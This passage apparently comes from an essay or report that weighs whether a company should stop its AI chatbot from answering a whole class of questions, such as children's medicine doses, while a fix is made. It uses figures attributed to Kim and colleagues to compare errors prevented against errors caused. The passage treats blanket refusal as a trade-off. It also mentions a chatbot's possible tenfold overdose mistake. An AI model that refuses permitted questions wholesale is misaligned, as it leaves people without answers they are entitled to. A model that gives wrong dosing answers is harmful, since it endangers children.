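A company can stop answering a whole class of questions, such as medicine doses for children, while it works on a correction. This also withholds the right answers. Based on the figures from Kim and colleagues, if the AI is wrong about 7% of questions in the class, withholding its answers would prevent about two wrong final answers per 100 questions. It would also cause about ten others, because people would make their own mistakes. This would be worthwhile only if the mistakes prevented were more than four times as harmful as the ones caused. That could easily be true of children's doses, if the chatbot's mistake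 is a tenfold overdose and a parent who gets no answer calls a pharmacist.
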